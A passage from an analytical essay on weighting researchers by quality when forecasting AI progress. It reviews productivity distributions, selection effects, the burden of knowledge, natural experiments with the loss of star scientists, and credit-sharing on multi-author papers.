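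Ibrahim and Zaki then separated lasting advantage from momentum. If a programmer has a permanent advantage, their first and twentieth projects should be nearly as similar in impact as two neighbouring projects. If one success merely helps the next, the similarity should fade with distance. They estimated that about a fifth of the persistence was permanent and the rest faded. This may be an underestimate, because the analysis included projects with no measurable impact, which were the majority. They avoid calling the permanent part ability, since it could include visibility and position. They detected no change in its importance after the release of ChatGPT, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

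*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the Q model misses changes within a career, because people's best works tend to come close together. A researcher-year during such a hot streak is worth more than one outside it. But the streaks begin at random points, so before a career starts there is no reason to give one of its years more weight than another.

### Past success and predictable success

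Daniel and Todd distinguish performance as it looks afterwards from performance as one could have predicted it. Most published figures describe the former, and they vary enormously by domain:

| Measure of past performance | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|
| Equity in Y Combinator startups | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, among well-cited authors | 26% |
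| Career citations of long-serving physicists | 7.2% |
| Papers by the same physicists | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs such as cook | 3.7% |

The groups behind these figures are not comparable. The physicists' 7.2%, for instance, is about a third of the 21% that Nielsen and Andersen found, probably in large part because the physicists had all stayed in research for 20 years.

A small example shows why weights based on past success overstate ability. Suppose a field has 200 researchers. Twenty are strong and have a 20% chance of making a breakthrough in any decade, and the other 180 have a 5% chance. Nobody can tell them apart except by results. On average, the first decade goes like this:

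| First decade | Strong | Ordinary | Total | Breakthroughs expected next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a breakthrough | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1.25 |
| Made none | 16 | 171 | 187 | 11.75 |

The 13 researchers who made all the breakthroughs were 6.5% of the group, but most of them were ordinary researchers who got lucky. In the next decade they should produce under 10% of the breakthroughs, so a forecaster who gave the other 187 a weight of zero would miss the rest. Each of the 13 is about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as each of the others. The true ratio between strong and ordinary researchers is four to one, but one decade of results isn't enough to justify weights that large for particular people.

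Citations give a more reliable estimate of a researcher's Q when the researcher has published more papers. Suppose a physicist's papers have typically received three times as many citations as other physicists' papers. Under the Q model, the best estimate of this physicist's Q is 1.2 times the median after one paper, 1.8 times after five and 2.6 times after 28. Citation totals should therefore count for less in a young field, where most people have short records.

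Forecasts of individual careers have often seemed more accurate than they were. Many of them predict the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. Daniel and Todd point out that this index keeps rising as old papers collect citations, so it can be predicted quite well without any knowledge of future work. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes research on physicists which found that such forecasts are almost entirely unreliable for people early in their careers.

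Daniel and Todd nevertheless conclude that predictable performance is heavy-tailed in science, because Q follows a lognormal distribution. Some readers of the review objected that a lognormal with little variation is practically indistinguishable from a bell curve. The data support this objection, since the top 1% of physicists hold 3.1% of the total Q, a smaller share than the top 1% of cooks have of their output. If the number of papers were also perfectly predictable, the physicists' share would rise to about 7%, so their predictable share probably lies between these two figures. Daniel and Todd write that the investigation made them a little less confident that very unequal predictable performance is common.

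Another objection was that citations are a winner-takes-most market. Researchers tend to cite the best paper on a subject even if the next best is nearly as good, just as few people buy the tenth-best economics textbook, so a scientist with a thousand times the citations may have done only slightly better work. Daniel replied that people who want to improve the world care about results, whether they came from talent or luck. That is fair for a funder who wants to know where impact came from, but it is less helpful for weighting researcher-years by marginal contribution. If the second-best paper would have served the field almost as well, the marginal contribution of the best one was small.

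### The Ortega hypothesis

In 1930 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. Sociologists later used the term "Ortega hypothesis" for the idea that breakthroughs rest on many small contributions by ordinary scientists. If the hypothesis is true, giving ordinary researchers low weights would be a mistake, even when their work is hardly ever cited.

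The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) against the idea that scientific progress depends on the small contributions of many ordinary scientists. They examined whose work physicists cited and found that even papers of minor importance drew disproportionately on a small number of eminent people. They suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

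Bornmann and colleagues (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested Ortega's idea on papers from 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. They reasoned that if Ortega was right, highly cited papers should rely on middling work as much as other papers do. But in every field, highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited work more often than middling papers did. They took this as support for what they called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

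Both studies are decent evidence that researchers use the work of eminent scientists more, but much weaker evidence that the field could do without other scientists. Top papers can draw more heavily on other top papers and still depend on data, instruments and checks that ordinary researchers supply, often without being cited. Citations may also exaggerate how much people use famous work. Simkin estimates, from misprints repeated across reference lists, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers.

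Some ordinary scientists also contribute to breakthrough papers. The magazine Cosmos describes a study of 8.2 million authors in which a small top class did much of its work with colleagues from the middle and lower classes, and gained more from these collaborations than those colleagues did. In the study by Ioannidis and colleagues, 412 of the 3,190 most-cited papers had no author from the continuously publishing core.

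Another problem with the Coles' suggestion about employing fewer scientists is that someone would have to choose whom to keep. In the example of 200 researchers, a funder who dismissed everyone without a breakthrough would save 187 salaries and lose about 90% of the next decade's breakthroughs.

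## How average quality can change as a field grows

Quality-weighted effort is the number of researchers, N, times their average weight. That average depends only on the distribution of productivity, so if the distribution stays the same as a field grows, effort grows at the same rate as headcount, as in the ten-person field.

Suppose a field grows by 11% a year for 64 years, close to Davidson's figure for AI. Its headcount rises about 800-fold, for example from 100 researchers to 80,000. Here are three such fields:

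| Weights | Average weight | Effort with 100 researchers | Effort with 80,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 | 1 | 100 | 80,000 | 800-fold |
| Top 10% have 10, the rest 1 | 1.9 | 190 | 152,000 | 800-fold |
| Top 1% have 1,000, the rest 1 | 11 | 1,099 | 879,200 | 800-fold |

In the third field, 1% of the researchers do 91% of the work, and headcount still gives the right growth rate.

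The result holds only if the average approaches a fixed value as the field grows, and it doesn't if the tail of the distribution is heavy enough. Under Lotka's inverse-square law, taken literally, average output rises with the logarithm of N, because a larger field is more likely to include an extraordinarily productive researcher. Effort would then grow about 2,000-fold, or 12.6% a year, instead of 800-fold. This is probably an upper bound, because real researchers have limited working hours.

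For average quality to stay constant, the mix of ages also has to stay the same. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer careers, so young researchers are less able on average. It also found that the quality of a person's work declines over their career, which raises the quality of young researchers' work relative to that of older ones. Steady growth keeps the mix of ages constant, so neither effect changes average quality until the growth rate changes. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) gives illustrative figures of 17% joining and 10% leaving each year. At those rates, newcomers make up about 16% of the field, and their share would fall to 10% if growth stopped.

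### Price's slower-growing elite

In 1963 Price claimed that good scientists multiply more slowly than scientists in general. Under his square-root law, a field of N scientists has an elite of √N, so when the field grows 11% a year, the elite grows 5.4% (√1.11 ≈ 1.054). Over 64 years, the field grows about 800-fold and the elite only 28-fold, from 10 people to 283.

Two years later, Price estimated that in a country with 1,000,000 publishing scientists, 1,000 would write half the papers and probably 70–80% of the important ones. He also suggested that the logarithm of the number of authors might measure the stature of a field's core literature. On that measure, if headcount grew exponentially, stature would rise by only a constant amount each year.

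Most tests of Price's square-root law have contradicted it, but even if it were true, it would not imply that effort grows as √N. Under the law, an elite of √N researchers writes half the papers and everyone else writes the other half. If the field grows 800-fold and output per head outside the elite stays constant, both halves must grow about 800-fold, so each member of the elite must write about 28 times as many papers as before. Effort grows only 28-fold if elite researchers contribute no more per head than they used to and nobody else's work counts, but Price's law supports neither assumption.

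Price's law is also incompatible with a constant distribution. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021), a blog post, shows this with a hypothetical merger of ten identical research communities, each with 100 authors, ten of whom write half the papers. After the merger, 100 of the 1,000 authors write half the papers, whereas the law predicts 32. The merger changed nobody's work, so whether the law holds depends partly on how one draws the field's boundaries.

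Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, tested Price's claim about good scientists more directly. They counted new assistant professors in American physics departments between 1963 and 1975, when hiring sharply rose and then fell. The share of each cohort whose work received at least one citation in the first three years stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute is proportional to the number who enter.

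The study is more informative because it covers both a boom and a bust, and any fall in standards during the boom should have reversed during the bust. But one citation is a low threshold, so the number of physicists capable of outstanding work could have grown more slowly than the field without affecting the result.

### A fixed pool, entered best first

Effort can also grow as slowly as √N if the ablest people join first. Suppose there is a fixed pool of M potential researchers, the least able of whom has a quality of 1, and the share with quality above q is q^(−a). This is a Pareto distribution, a power law whose exponent a is one lower than the exponent in Lotka's formula, so a = 2 corresponds to a Lotka exponent of 3.

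The person at rank r in the pool has quality q if r people are at least that good, so

r = M × q^(−a), which gives q = (M/r)^(1/a)

Adding up the quality of the best N people gives, for a above 1, approximately

E = a/(a−1) × M^(1/a) × N^(1−1/a)

Since M is fixed, effort grows as N^(1−1/a), which is √N when a is 2. In that case, each new entrant is half as good as the average researcher in the field and so lowers the average.

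If people enter at random instead, each newcomer is on average as good as those already there, and effort grows in line with N. For a pool of a million people and an a of 2, the two cases compare as follows:

| Researchers | Average quality, best first | Effort, best first | Average quality, random | Effort, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 2 | 200 |
| 80,000 | 7.1 | 566,000 | 2 | 160,000 |
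| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 | 2 | 2,000,000 |

Between the first two rows, effort grows 28-fold if the best people enter first and 800-fold if people enter in random order. The best-first field grows by a smaller factor because it started with its best people, but it has more total effort at every size until the pool runs out.

The tail exponent determines how much this matters:

| Exponent a | Top 1%'s share of the pool's total quality | Yearly growth of effort if headcount grows 11% | Growth over 64 years |
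|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 3.5% | 9-fold |
| 2 | 10% | 5.4% | 28-fold |
| 3 | 5% | 7.2% | 86-fold |
| 5 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 210-fold |

As a approaches 1, which corresponds to Lotka's inverse-square law, effort grows only as the logarithm of N, as in Price's suggestion about core literature. If entry is random and the distribution is the same, effort grows slightly faster than headcount. We therefore can't infer much about growth from inequality without knowing who enters first.

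For the physicists studied by Sinatra and colleagues, the top 1%'s predictable share is 3.1% to 7%. A share of 3.1% corresponds to a value of about 4.1 for a, and a share of 7% to about 2.4. Strict best-first entry would then reduce 11% growth to between 6% and 8%. These estimates are rough because the data fit a lognormal and people in the wider pool might differ more from one another than established physicists do.

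Strict best-first entry is also an extreme assumption, because nobody can rank potential researchers reliably before they start, and many of the most able will prefer medicine or finance. Actual entry presumably falls between the two cases, and so would growth in effort.

### A pool that widens

In the formula, average quality depends only on N/M, the fraction of the pool that has entered the field. If the pool grows as fast as the field, average quality stays constant, even if researchers enter strictly in order of quality, best first. If the pool grows faster, average quality rises and headcount understates the growth of quality-weighted effort.

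If a is 2 and headcount grows by 11% a year, effort grows by 8% a year when the pool grows by 5%, and by 13% when the pool grows by 15%. The pool is the people who could realistically join the field, not everyone with the talent. It grows when more countries build universities, when employers stop excluding women or minorities, and when a subject becomes famous or well paid enough to attract people from other fields. Price expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate after growth slowed in the richest countries.

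The pool of potential AI researchers must have grown enormously since 1956, when few people had access to a computer and hardly anyone could have heard of the field, which had only just got its name. The early researchers may have been exceptional, but they can't have been the most talented people in the world for the work. It is much harder to say whether the pool grew faster than the field.

### Selection into American research

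The best estimate of how average ability changes as research expands comes from Ekerdt and Wu (2024), *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, and covers the whole American research workforce. In their model, people differ in three kinds of ability: one useful in any graduate job, one useful only in research, and one useful only in other graduate work. People choose whether to go to college, and then whether to become researchers, based on which option would leave them best off. The distribution of abilities stays fixed, while wages and the cost of college change.

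In this model, expansion lowers average ability only if the next person to enter is less able than the average researcher. If the best potential researchers had all been working in banks, for example, higher research pay would attract them and raise the average.

Ability can't be observed directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They used a national survey of graduates to identify people whose main work was research or development, and combined it with census data going back to 1960. By 2017, researchers had risen from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force. But the share of graduates who were researchers had fallen from 5.6% to 3.7%, because graduates had grown faster, from 10.5% to 37% of the labour force.

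The survey also followed some people over time. Those who left research had earned about 8% less than the researchers who stayed. Those who moved into research from other graduate jobs had earned nearly 20% more than the colleagues they left. If the people who switched were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work, this suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Researchers' earnings also became more unequal after 1960, as one would expect if less able people were joining research.

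Ekerdt and Wu fitted the model to these patterns and estimated that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. In a 2026 revision, they put the fall at 52.6% by 2021. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The simple pool formula gives a similar fall of 47% if graduates enter best first, a is 2, and graduates' share of the labour force rises 3.5-fold.

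A fall in researchers' average ability would explain much of the decline in research productivity, which is the growth in the economy's overall efficiency divided by the number of researchers. Efficiency growth has been roughly constant or declining while the number of researchers has multiplied. In the 2024 version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, headcount grows by 2.6% a year and average ability falls by about 1.2% a year, so lower ability accounts for 46% of the decline. The same version also gives the growth in headcount as sixfold, or 3.2% a year, which would reduce the share to about 37%. The share in the paper's latest abstract is half.

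The correction matters for long-run growth. In the model, the flow of new ideas is

new ideas = A^φ × Z

where A is the stock of existing ideas, Z is quality-weighted effort, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A negative φ means that each discovery makes the next one harder. Using headcount for Z, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of −0.72. After they allow for falling ability it is 0.07, so past discoveries hardly help or hinder at all. Predicted long-run income growth rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year if the population grows by 1%.

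Some independent evidence suggests that ability fell. American scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on an armed forces aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded PhD places.

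The size of the fall is less certain. The estimate attributes the entire increase in earnings inequality among graduates to selection, although new technology or weaker unions could also have widened pay gaps. According to the 2026 appendix, if a tenth of the increase had some other cause, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller, at around 45%.

The model also leaves out most of the ways the pool could have widened. Ekerdt and Wu tested one of them, immigration, using data from 1970 onwards. Their standard estimate for this period is a fall of 37.6%. When they attributed all differences between immigrants and natives to ability, the fall was 31.7%. They regard the second figure as a bound at best, because the assumption behind it implies the average immigrant has more research ability than 95% of American-born workers.

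The halving does not apply directly to AI, because it comes from a rising share of the whole population going to college, while AI could grow for decades by attracting strong people from physics or mathematics. Even if average ability in AI had fallen by 1.2% a year, 11% growth in headcount would still mean 9.7% growth in effort. That is a much smaller correction than Price's, which gives 5.4% growth.

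### The burden of knowledge

Researchers can also achieve less without being any less able. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by specialising, but specialists can do less alone and must rely more on teams. Jones derived six predictions from a formal model, tested them on data about individual inventors, and found evidence consistent with all six. The model can also explain why doctorates have become longer.

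One objection to the burden of knowledge argument is that new theories replace old ones, so students can skip whatever is obsolete. A commenter on *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong that criticises the argument, replied that Newton's mechanics is still a very good approximation in simple conditions, and that anyone who develops a new model has to master the old one to explain why the new one is better. The reply seems right about researchers at the frontier, though it doesn't show that the total amount to learn always rises.

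A heavier burden of knowledge is easy to confuse with lower ability among newcomers, because both reduce output per researcher as a field grows. Suppose a field grows from 100 people to 400 and average output halves, from 1 unit to 0.5. If the newcomers are less able, the best 100 people still produce 1 unit each and the other 300 produce a third of a unit each, so cutting the field back to its best 100 would restore the old average. If the burden of knowledge is the cause, people as able as the founders now produce only 0.5 units each, and cutting the field back to 100 would leave it producing 50 units in total.

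Ekerdt and Wu found that American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-inventors. The gap is consistent with inventors having become less able, though Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that a growing burden of knowledge could explain part of it, since a few years of experience may prepare an inventor less well than they once did.

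Test scores from before a career begins are better evidence, because they can't reflect how much there is to learn in a field the person hasn't entered. Earnings also help, because Ekerdt and Wu argue that researchers' earnings should become more unequal if less able people join, but not if research becomes harder for everyone. That argument is weaker if the difficulty rises much more in some specialities than in others.

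Forecasters need to distinguish selection from the growing burden of knowledge because only selection changes the mix of people. A fall in ability clearly belongs in the quality weights. A heavier burden makes the problem harder for researchers of any ability, and many forecasts already account for rising difficulty elsewhere. In Davidson's preferred version, for example, a researcher-year already counts for less as the total grows. A forecaster who also lowered the weights of recent researchers because they have more to learn could count the same difficulty twice.

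## Natural experiments with the loss and arrival of leading scientists

Citations are a poor guide to a researcher's marginal contribution because they don't show how much of the work rivals would have done anyway or how much colleagues depended on that person. Comparing a star's collaborators with other scientists is also unreliable, because able people seek each other out and the collaborators would probably publish more than average even without the star's help.

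Deaths, expulsions and mass migrations largely avoid this problem, since they are rarely related to the state of the field. Economists usually estimate the effect by taking the change in output among the people affected and subtracting the change among similar people elsewhere. If a dead scientist's collaborators publish 10% less and comparable scientists publish 2% less over the same years, the death explains about 8 percentage points of the fall.

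### Collaborators after a sudden death

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, started from 10,349 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession judged by funding, citations, patents and honours. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. These 112 stars had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, about 47 each. Azoulay and colleagues matched almost every co-author with a scientist who had a similar career but whose star co-author was still alive. They then compared the two groups' papers, giving more weight to those in highly cited journals.

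The co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Part of the decline came from losing the papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers also fell, by about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear and never reversed, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

By the study's estimates, co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost about 17% of their output, while the others lost about 6.5%. Those at the star's own institution fared no worse than those far away, and co-authors did not suffer more when the star had sat on the panels that award government grants. The loss of a partner on current projects doesn't explain much of the decline either, since the typical pair had not published together for eight years. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, although they can't rule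 out the loss of some other kinds of help, such as influence with journal editors.

A 5% fall across 47 co-authors adds up to the work of about two and a half of them. The star's own output was lost too. Stars had published about 140 papers each by the time they died, 1.6 times as many as the average co-author's 88. The total loss was therefore equal to the work of about four co-authors. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out co-authors who worked outside medical schools and makes no allowance for anyone who took over the star's problems. The co-authors were also not typical scientists, since more than a quarter of them belonged to the elite group themselves.

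### Outsiders who enter after the death

Finding out who takes over after a star dies requires looking beyond the star's circle. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined 452 deaths, including deaths after a long illness. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find closely related papers by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, and treated each resulting cluster as a small subfield. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with about 31,000 similar ones around the work of stars who were still alive, and excluded the stars' own papers from the count.

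After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The 20.7% drop is much larger than the 8% in the earlier study, probably because it counts only papers on the star's own subjects, and some collaborators may have switched to other subjects.

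The new work was unusually good, at least by citations. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers in the top 1% but no more in the bottom quarter. Most of the growth came from people who had done little in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

Hardly any of the stars had been in a position to keep outsiders out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel and only three had edited a journal. But outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the most cited stars, compared with 4% after the deaths of the less cited. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter when the star's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions, though most of these differences were not statistically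 significant.

If this is right, some of a star's apparent contribution displaces work that others would have done. However, the newcomers wrote more papers in the dead star's subfield and fewer elsewhere, with no increase in total, so they made up the subfield's losses partly by doing less work on other subjects. For a forecaster who counts all AI research, newcomers replace lost work only if they come from outside AI, for example from physics.

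The subfields that gained most were also those in which the star's research programme had been losing momentum. Part of the result may therefore reflect the decline of those programmes, and it would be a mistake to assume that a field would benefit from losing a star at their peak.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 18% of their mathematicians, 14% of their physicists and 13% of their chemists. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some other departments lost nobody. The dismissed scholars included some of the most eminent in their fields, such as the mathematicians Richard Courant and John von Neumann.

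Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) followed everyone who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. It measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations and used the dismissals to isolate the effect of a change in quality. A fall in quality of one standard deviation reduced a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by about 10 percentage points. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students of highly cited professors suffered most.

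These losses are in addition to those in the American study of co-authors, which looked at established faculty, not students. A scientist who trains many successful students may therefore deserve a higher weight than one based only on their own papers. But if those students stay in the field, the weights on their own researcher-years already reflect that training, so adding it to the scientist's weight would count it twice.

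The dismissed professors' colleagues who remained in badly hit departments, by contrast, did no worse than scientists in departments that had lost nobody. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, found this using the publications of all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at Germany's 33 universities. The result held even when he looked only at colleagues in the same speciality. The published version (2012) adds that even very good scientists made no difference to their local peers.

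Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and losing a better one reduced it more. But this applied only to pairs who had published together in the previous four years. In the American study, output fell even among people whose joint work with the star was long past. The difference may come from the discipline or the period, but in both countries having worked with the missing scientist mattered much more than having had an office nearby.

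In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) also compared the loss of scientists with the loss of university facilities, which Allied bombing later destroyed more or less regardless of how good the science was. He found that losing 10% of a department's scientific talent lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations only temporarily. Dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists.

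Departments probably suffered for so long, even though the remaining staff carried on as before, because they lost the work of those who had left and didn't manage to hire equally good replacements. The figures exaggerate the loss to science as a whole, since many of the exiles continued their research abroad, most often in the United States.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's summary of *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). In that paper, Borjas and Doran studied what happened to the Americans who had to compete with the emigrants.

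The comparison relies on the long isolation of Soviet mathematics. Soviet authorities had opened letters from abroad and restricted travel and publication, so Soviet and American mathematicians had come to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet collapse, Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new rivals, while American statisticians faced hardly any. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so the Americans can't have chosen their specialities with it in mind.

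American mathematicians welcomed the newcomers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that it had "been fantastic". But Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. The weaker ones often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. Students of Soviet emigrants did better than other students at the same institutions, but students of Americans who worked on Soviet-style topics did worse, and these losses outweighed the gains overall. Borjas and Doran also report in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans moved out of the fields that had received many emigrants.

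The emigrants' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. On the face of it, several hundred renowned mathematicians added almost nothing to the total.

That conclusion would be too strong, because the number of university posts and journal pages was limited. If a journal prints the same number of papers every year, a count of papers can't rise much however good the new authors are. The study does show that able newcomers partly displace other people when jobs are scarce. Such displacement should matter less in AI during its periods of fast growth, when employers have been adding jobs.

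### Universities and firms that hire stars

The effect of hiring a star is harder to isolate than the effect of a star's death, because universities choose when to hire, and a department that can attract a star may already be improving. *Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) found that a star's arrival didn't make a department's existing members more productive overall, because those who worked on related subjects gained while the others lost. The main benefit was that the department then recruited better people. Most of those recruits would presumably have done research somewhere else, so the department's gain is again larger than the field's.

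The economists Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby found that American biotechnology firms tended to start when and where star scientists were active. Their explanation is that new techniques are hard to learn from papers and spread mainly among people who work together. If so, a star may be very hard to replace for the first few years after a discovery and much easier to replace later, once many people know the technique. But the pattern is better evidence that stars influence where an industry begins than that the industry would have failed to begin without them.

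### Whether 50 times the citations means 50 times the loss

Suppose one researcher has 50 times as many citations as another. A weight of 50 would be right if the field would lose 50 times as much without the first researcher as without the second. None of these studies can test this directly, because they measure what happens when a field loses leading scientists, not ordinary ones.

The best available substitute is to compare stars with other stars. *Superstar Extinction* found that co-authors lost about 11% of their output after a star died if the star had been in the top quarter of the elite by citations, and about 3% otherwise. The top quarter probably had about three times as many citations as the rest, assuming that stars' citations follow a lognormal distribution with the study's reported average and median. The co-authors' losses may therefore have been roughly proportional to the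 star's citations. However, the estimates are so uncertain that the two groups' losses could have been equal, and a comparison across a threefold difference in citations is weak evidence about the effect of a fiftyfold difference.

Most of a highly cited researcher's weight comes from their own work, and here the answer depends on how much of it other people would have done anyway. The same question applies to the ordinary researcher. Here is how the ratio of the two losses changes, leaving aside any effect on collaborators:

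| Share of the star's work others would replace | Share of the ordinary researcher's work others would replace | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50 |
| 80% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 |
| 50% | 90% | 250 |

Replacement makes 50 too high only if stars are easier to replace than other people. There are some reasons to think they are. Problems that lead to famous papers tend to attract several rivals, while a minor measurement may attract no one else. Outsiders also produced highly cited papers after a star's death. The number of extra papers they wrote, minus the number lost by collaborators, would equal the output of a star who had written about 5% of the subfield's literature.

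On the other hand, a department can usually fill an ordinary post with someone about as good, but the German departments could not find comparable replacements for the people they lost. The effects on students and collaborators add to the loss when a star leaves. On balance, the right weight seems more likely to be somewhat below the citation ratio than above it, especially since citations tend to exaggerate differences in the value of the work. But weights of 10 or 20 would fit the evidence about as well as 50, so a forecaster should try all three.

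### Effects that these studies miss

The studies compare one group of scientists with another, so they can't detect an effect that both groups share. If a star's death slowed all of biology, the comparison group would slow too, and the estimated effect could be zero. This is a serious gap for forecasting AGI, which depends on how fast the entire field moves. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would have to include the benefits a field received while the star was alive, but say they can't think of an experiment that would reveal them.

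The timing of the deaths widens the gap. The stars in the two American studies typically died in their late fifties or early sixties, when everyone could already use their most important ideas. The results therefore measure the value of the last years of a distinguished career. They don't show what would have happened if the same person had left science at 25, which is closer to what we want to know about the founders of AI.

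The history of Soviet mathematics suggests that such early losses could matter a great deal. Andrey Kolmogorov made major advances in probability from the 1930s and built up a school in Moscow, where the young Vladimir Arnold helped open up further subjects. The United States had no equivalent pair, and Borjas and Doran write that American mathematicians consequently did far less in these areas than their numbers would suggest. Soviet mathematicians never matched the American work on the topology of manifolds that John Milnor and Raoul Bott began in the 1950s. If Borjas and Doran are right, a large community can neglect a subject for decades because nobody happened to start it. This is a historical interpretation, not a measured effect, and it depends on two communities that rarely communicated. But it is evidence against the view that if one scientist doesn't start a subject, another always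 soon will.

The American studies also define stars so broadly that about one life scientist in twenty qualified. The average effect is therefore weak evidence about the one-in-ten-thousand scientists who would receive the largest quality weights.

Finally, the life sciences consist mostly of small subfields where independent laboratories pursue their own projects. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are enormous. Early AI research was probably more like pure mathematics, and training today's largest models is more like particle physics. An outsider with a good idea can't easily take over a dead star's problem if testing the idea requires computing power that only a few companies can afford. The nearest equivalent in medicine is subfields that rely on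 large clinical trials. A star's death had about the same effect there as elsewhere, but there were too few cases for a precise estimate.

It is also risky to apply the German comparison between people and buildings to AI, because AI research depends on computing power. A mathematician in the 1930s needed little more than a library, so a bombed department could recover quickly. But an AI company that lost most of its chips might have to stop training large models until it replaced them.

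## Team studies and large machine-learning projects

Most scientific papers have several authors, so anyone who weights individual researchers has to decide how to divide credit for joint work. In machine-learning projects with thousands of contributors, individual weights probably mean little.

### Dividing the credit for one paper

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares three counting rules. Full credit gives every author one whole paper, equal shares divide the paper by the number of authors, and first-author counting gives the whole paper to the first author. For a hypothetical paper by five researchers, the last column of the table gives an invented estimate of how much of the paper's value would have been lost if one of them had been absent and the other four had carried on.

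| Member | Full credit | Equal share | First-author credit | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed the method | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrote the software | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ran the experiments | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raised the money | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Checked the results | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |

Giving each person full credit counts one paper five times. Equal shares add up to one paper, but they give the person who proposed the method the same credit as the person who checked the results. The last column shows the difference between them, but its values add up to 2.7 papers.

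The estimates are sound. The paper needed both the method and the software, so losing either would have removed most of its value. When people depend on each other this much, weights that measure each person's marginal contribution add up to more than the group produced. Summing these weights across a whole field would overstate its total effort, and would also overstate its growth if teams have become larger.

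Equal shares are more useful for a field than for a person. A field's average equal share is the average number of papers each researcher is named on, divided by the average team size, so it doesn't rise when colleagues merely add one another's names to more papers.

Li and colleagues used this relationship to explain the growth of AI research on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in AI papers under equal shares, so output per author fell slightly. At that rate, a tenfold increase in papers would accompany a 10.6-fold increase in the number of authors. First-author counting gives 97.4%. For submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, the figure under equal shares is 101.4%.

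This supports Davidson's use of growth in papers as a stand-in for growth in headcount, at least since 2010. But most newcomers to arXiv's computer science section had published before, so some of the growth probably comes from existing researchers starting to post there. The mix of authors behind the stable average also changed. In computer science as a whole, Li and colleagues found that authors who kept publishing increased their output, while many less productive newcomers held the average down.

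### The growth of teams and a recent reversal

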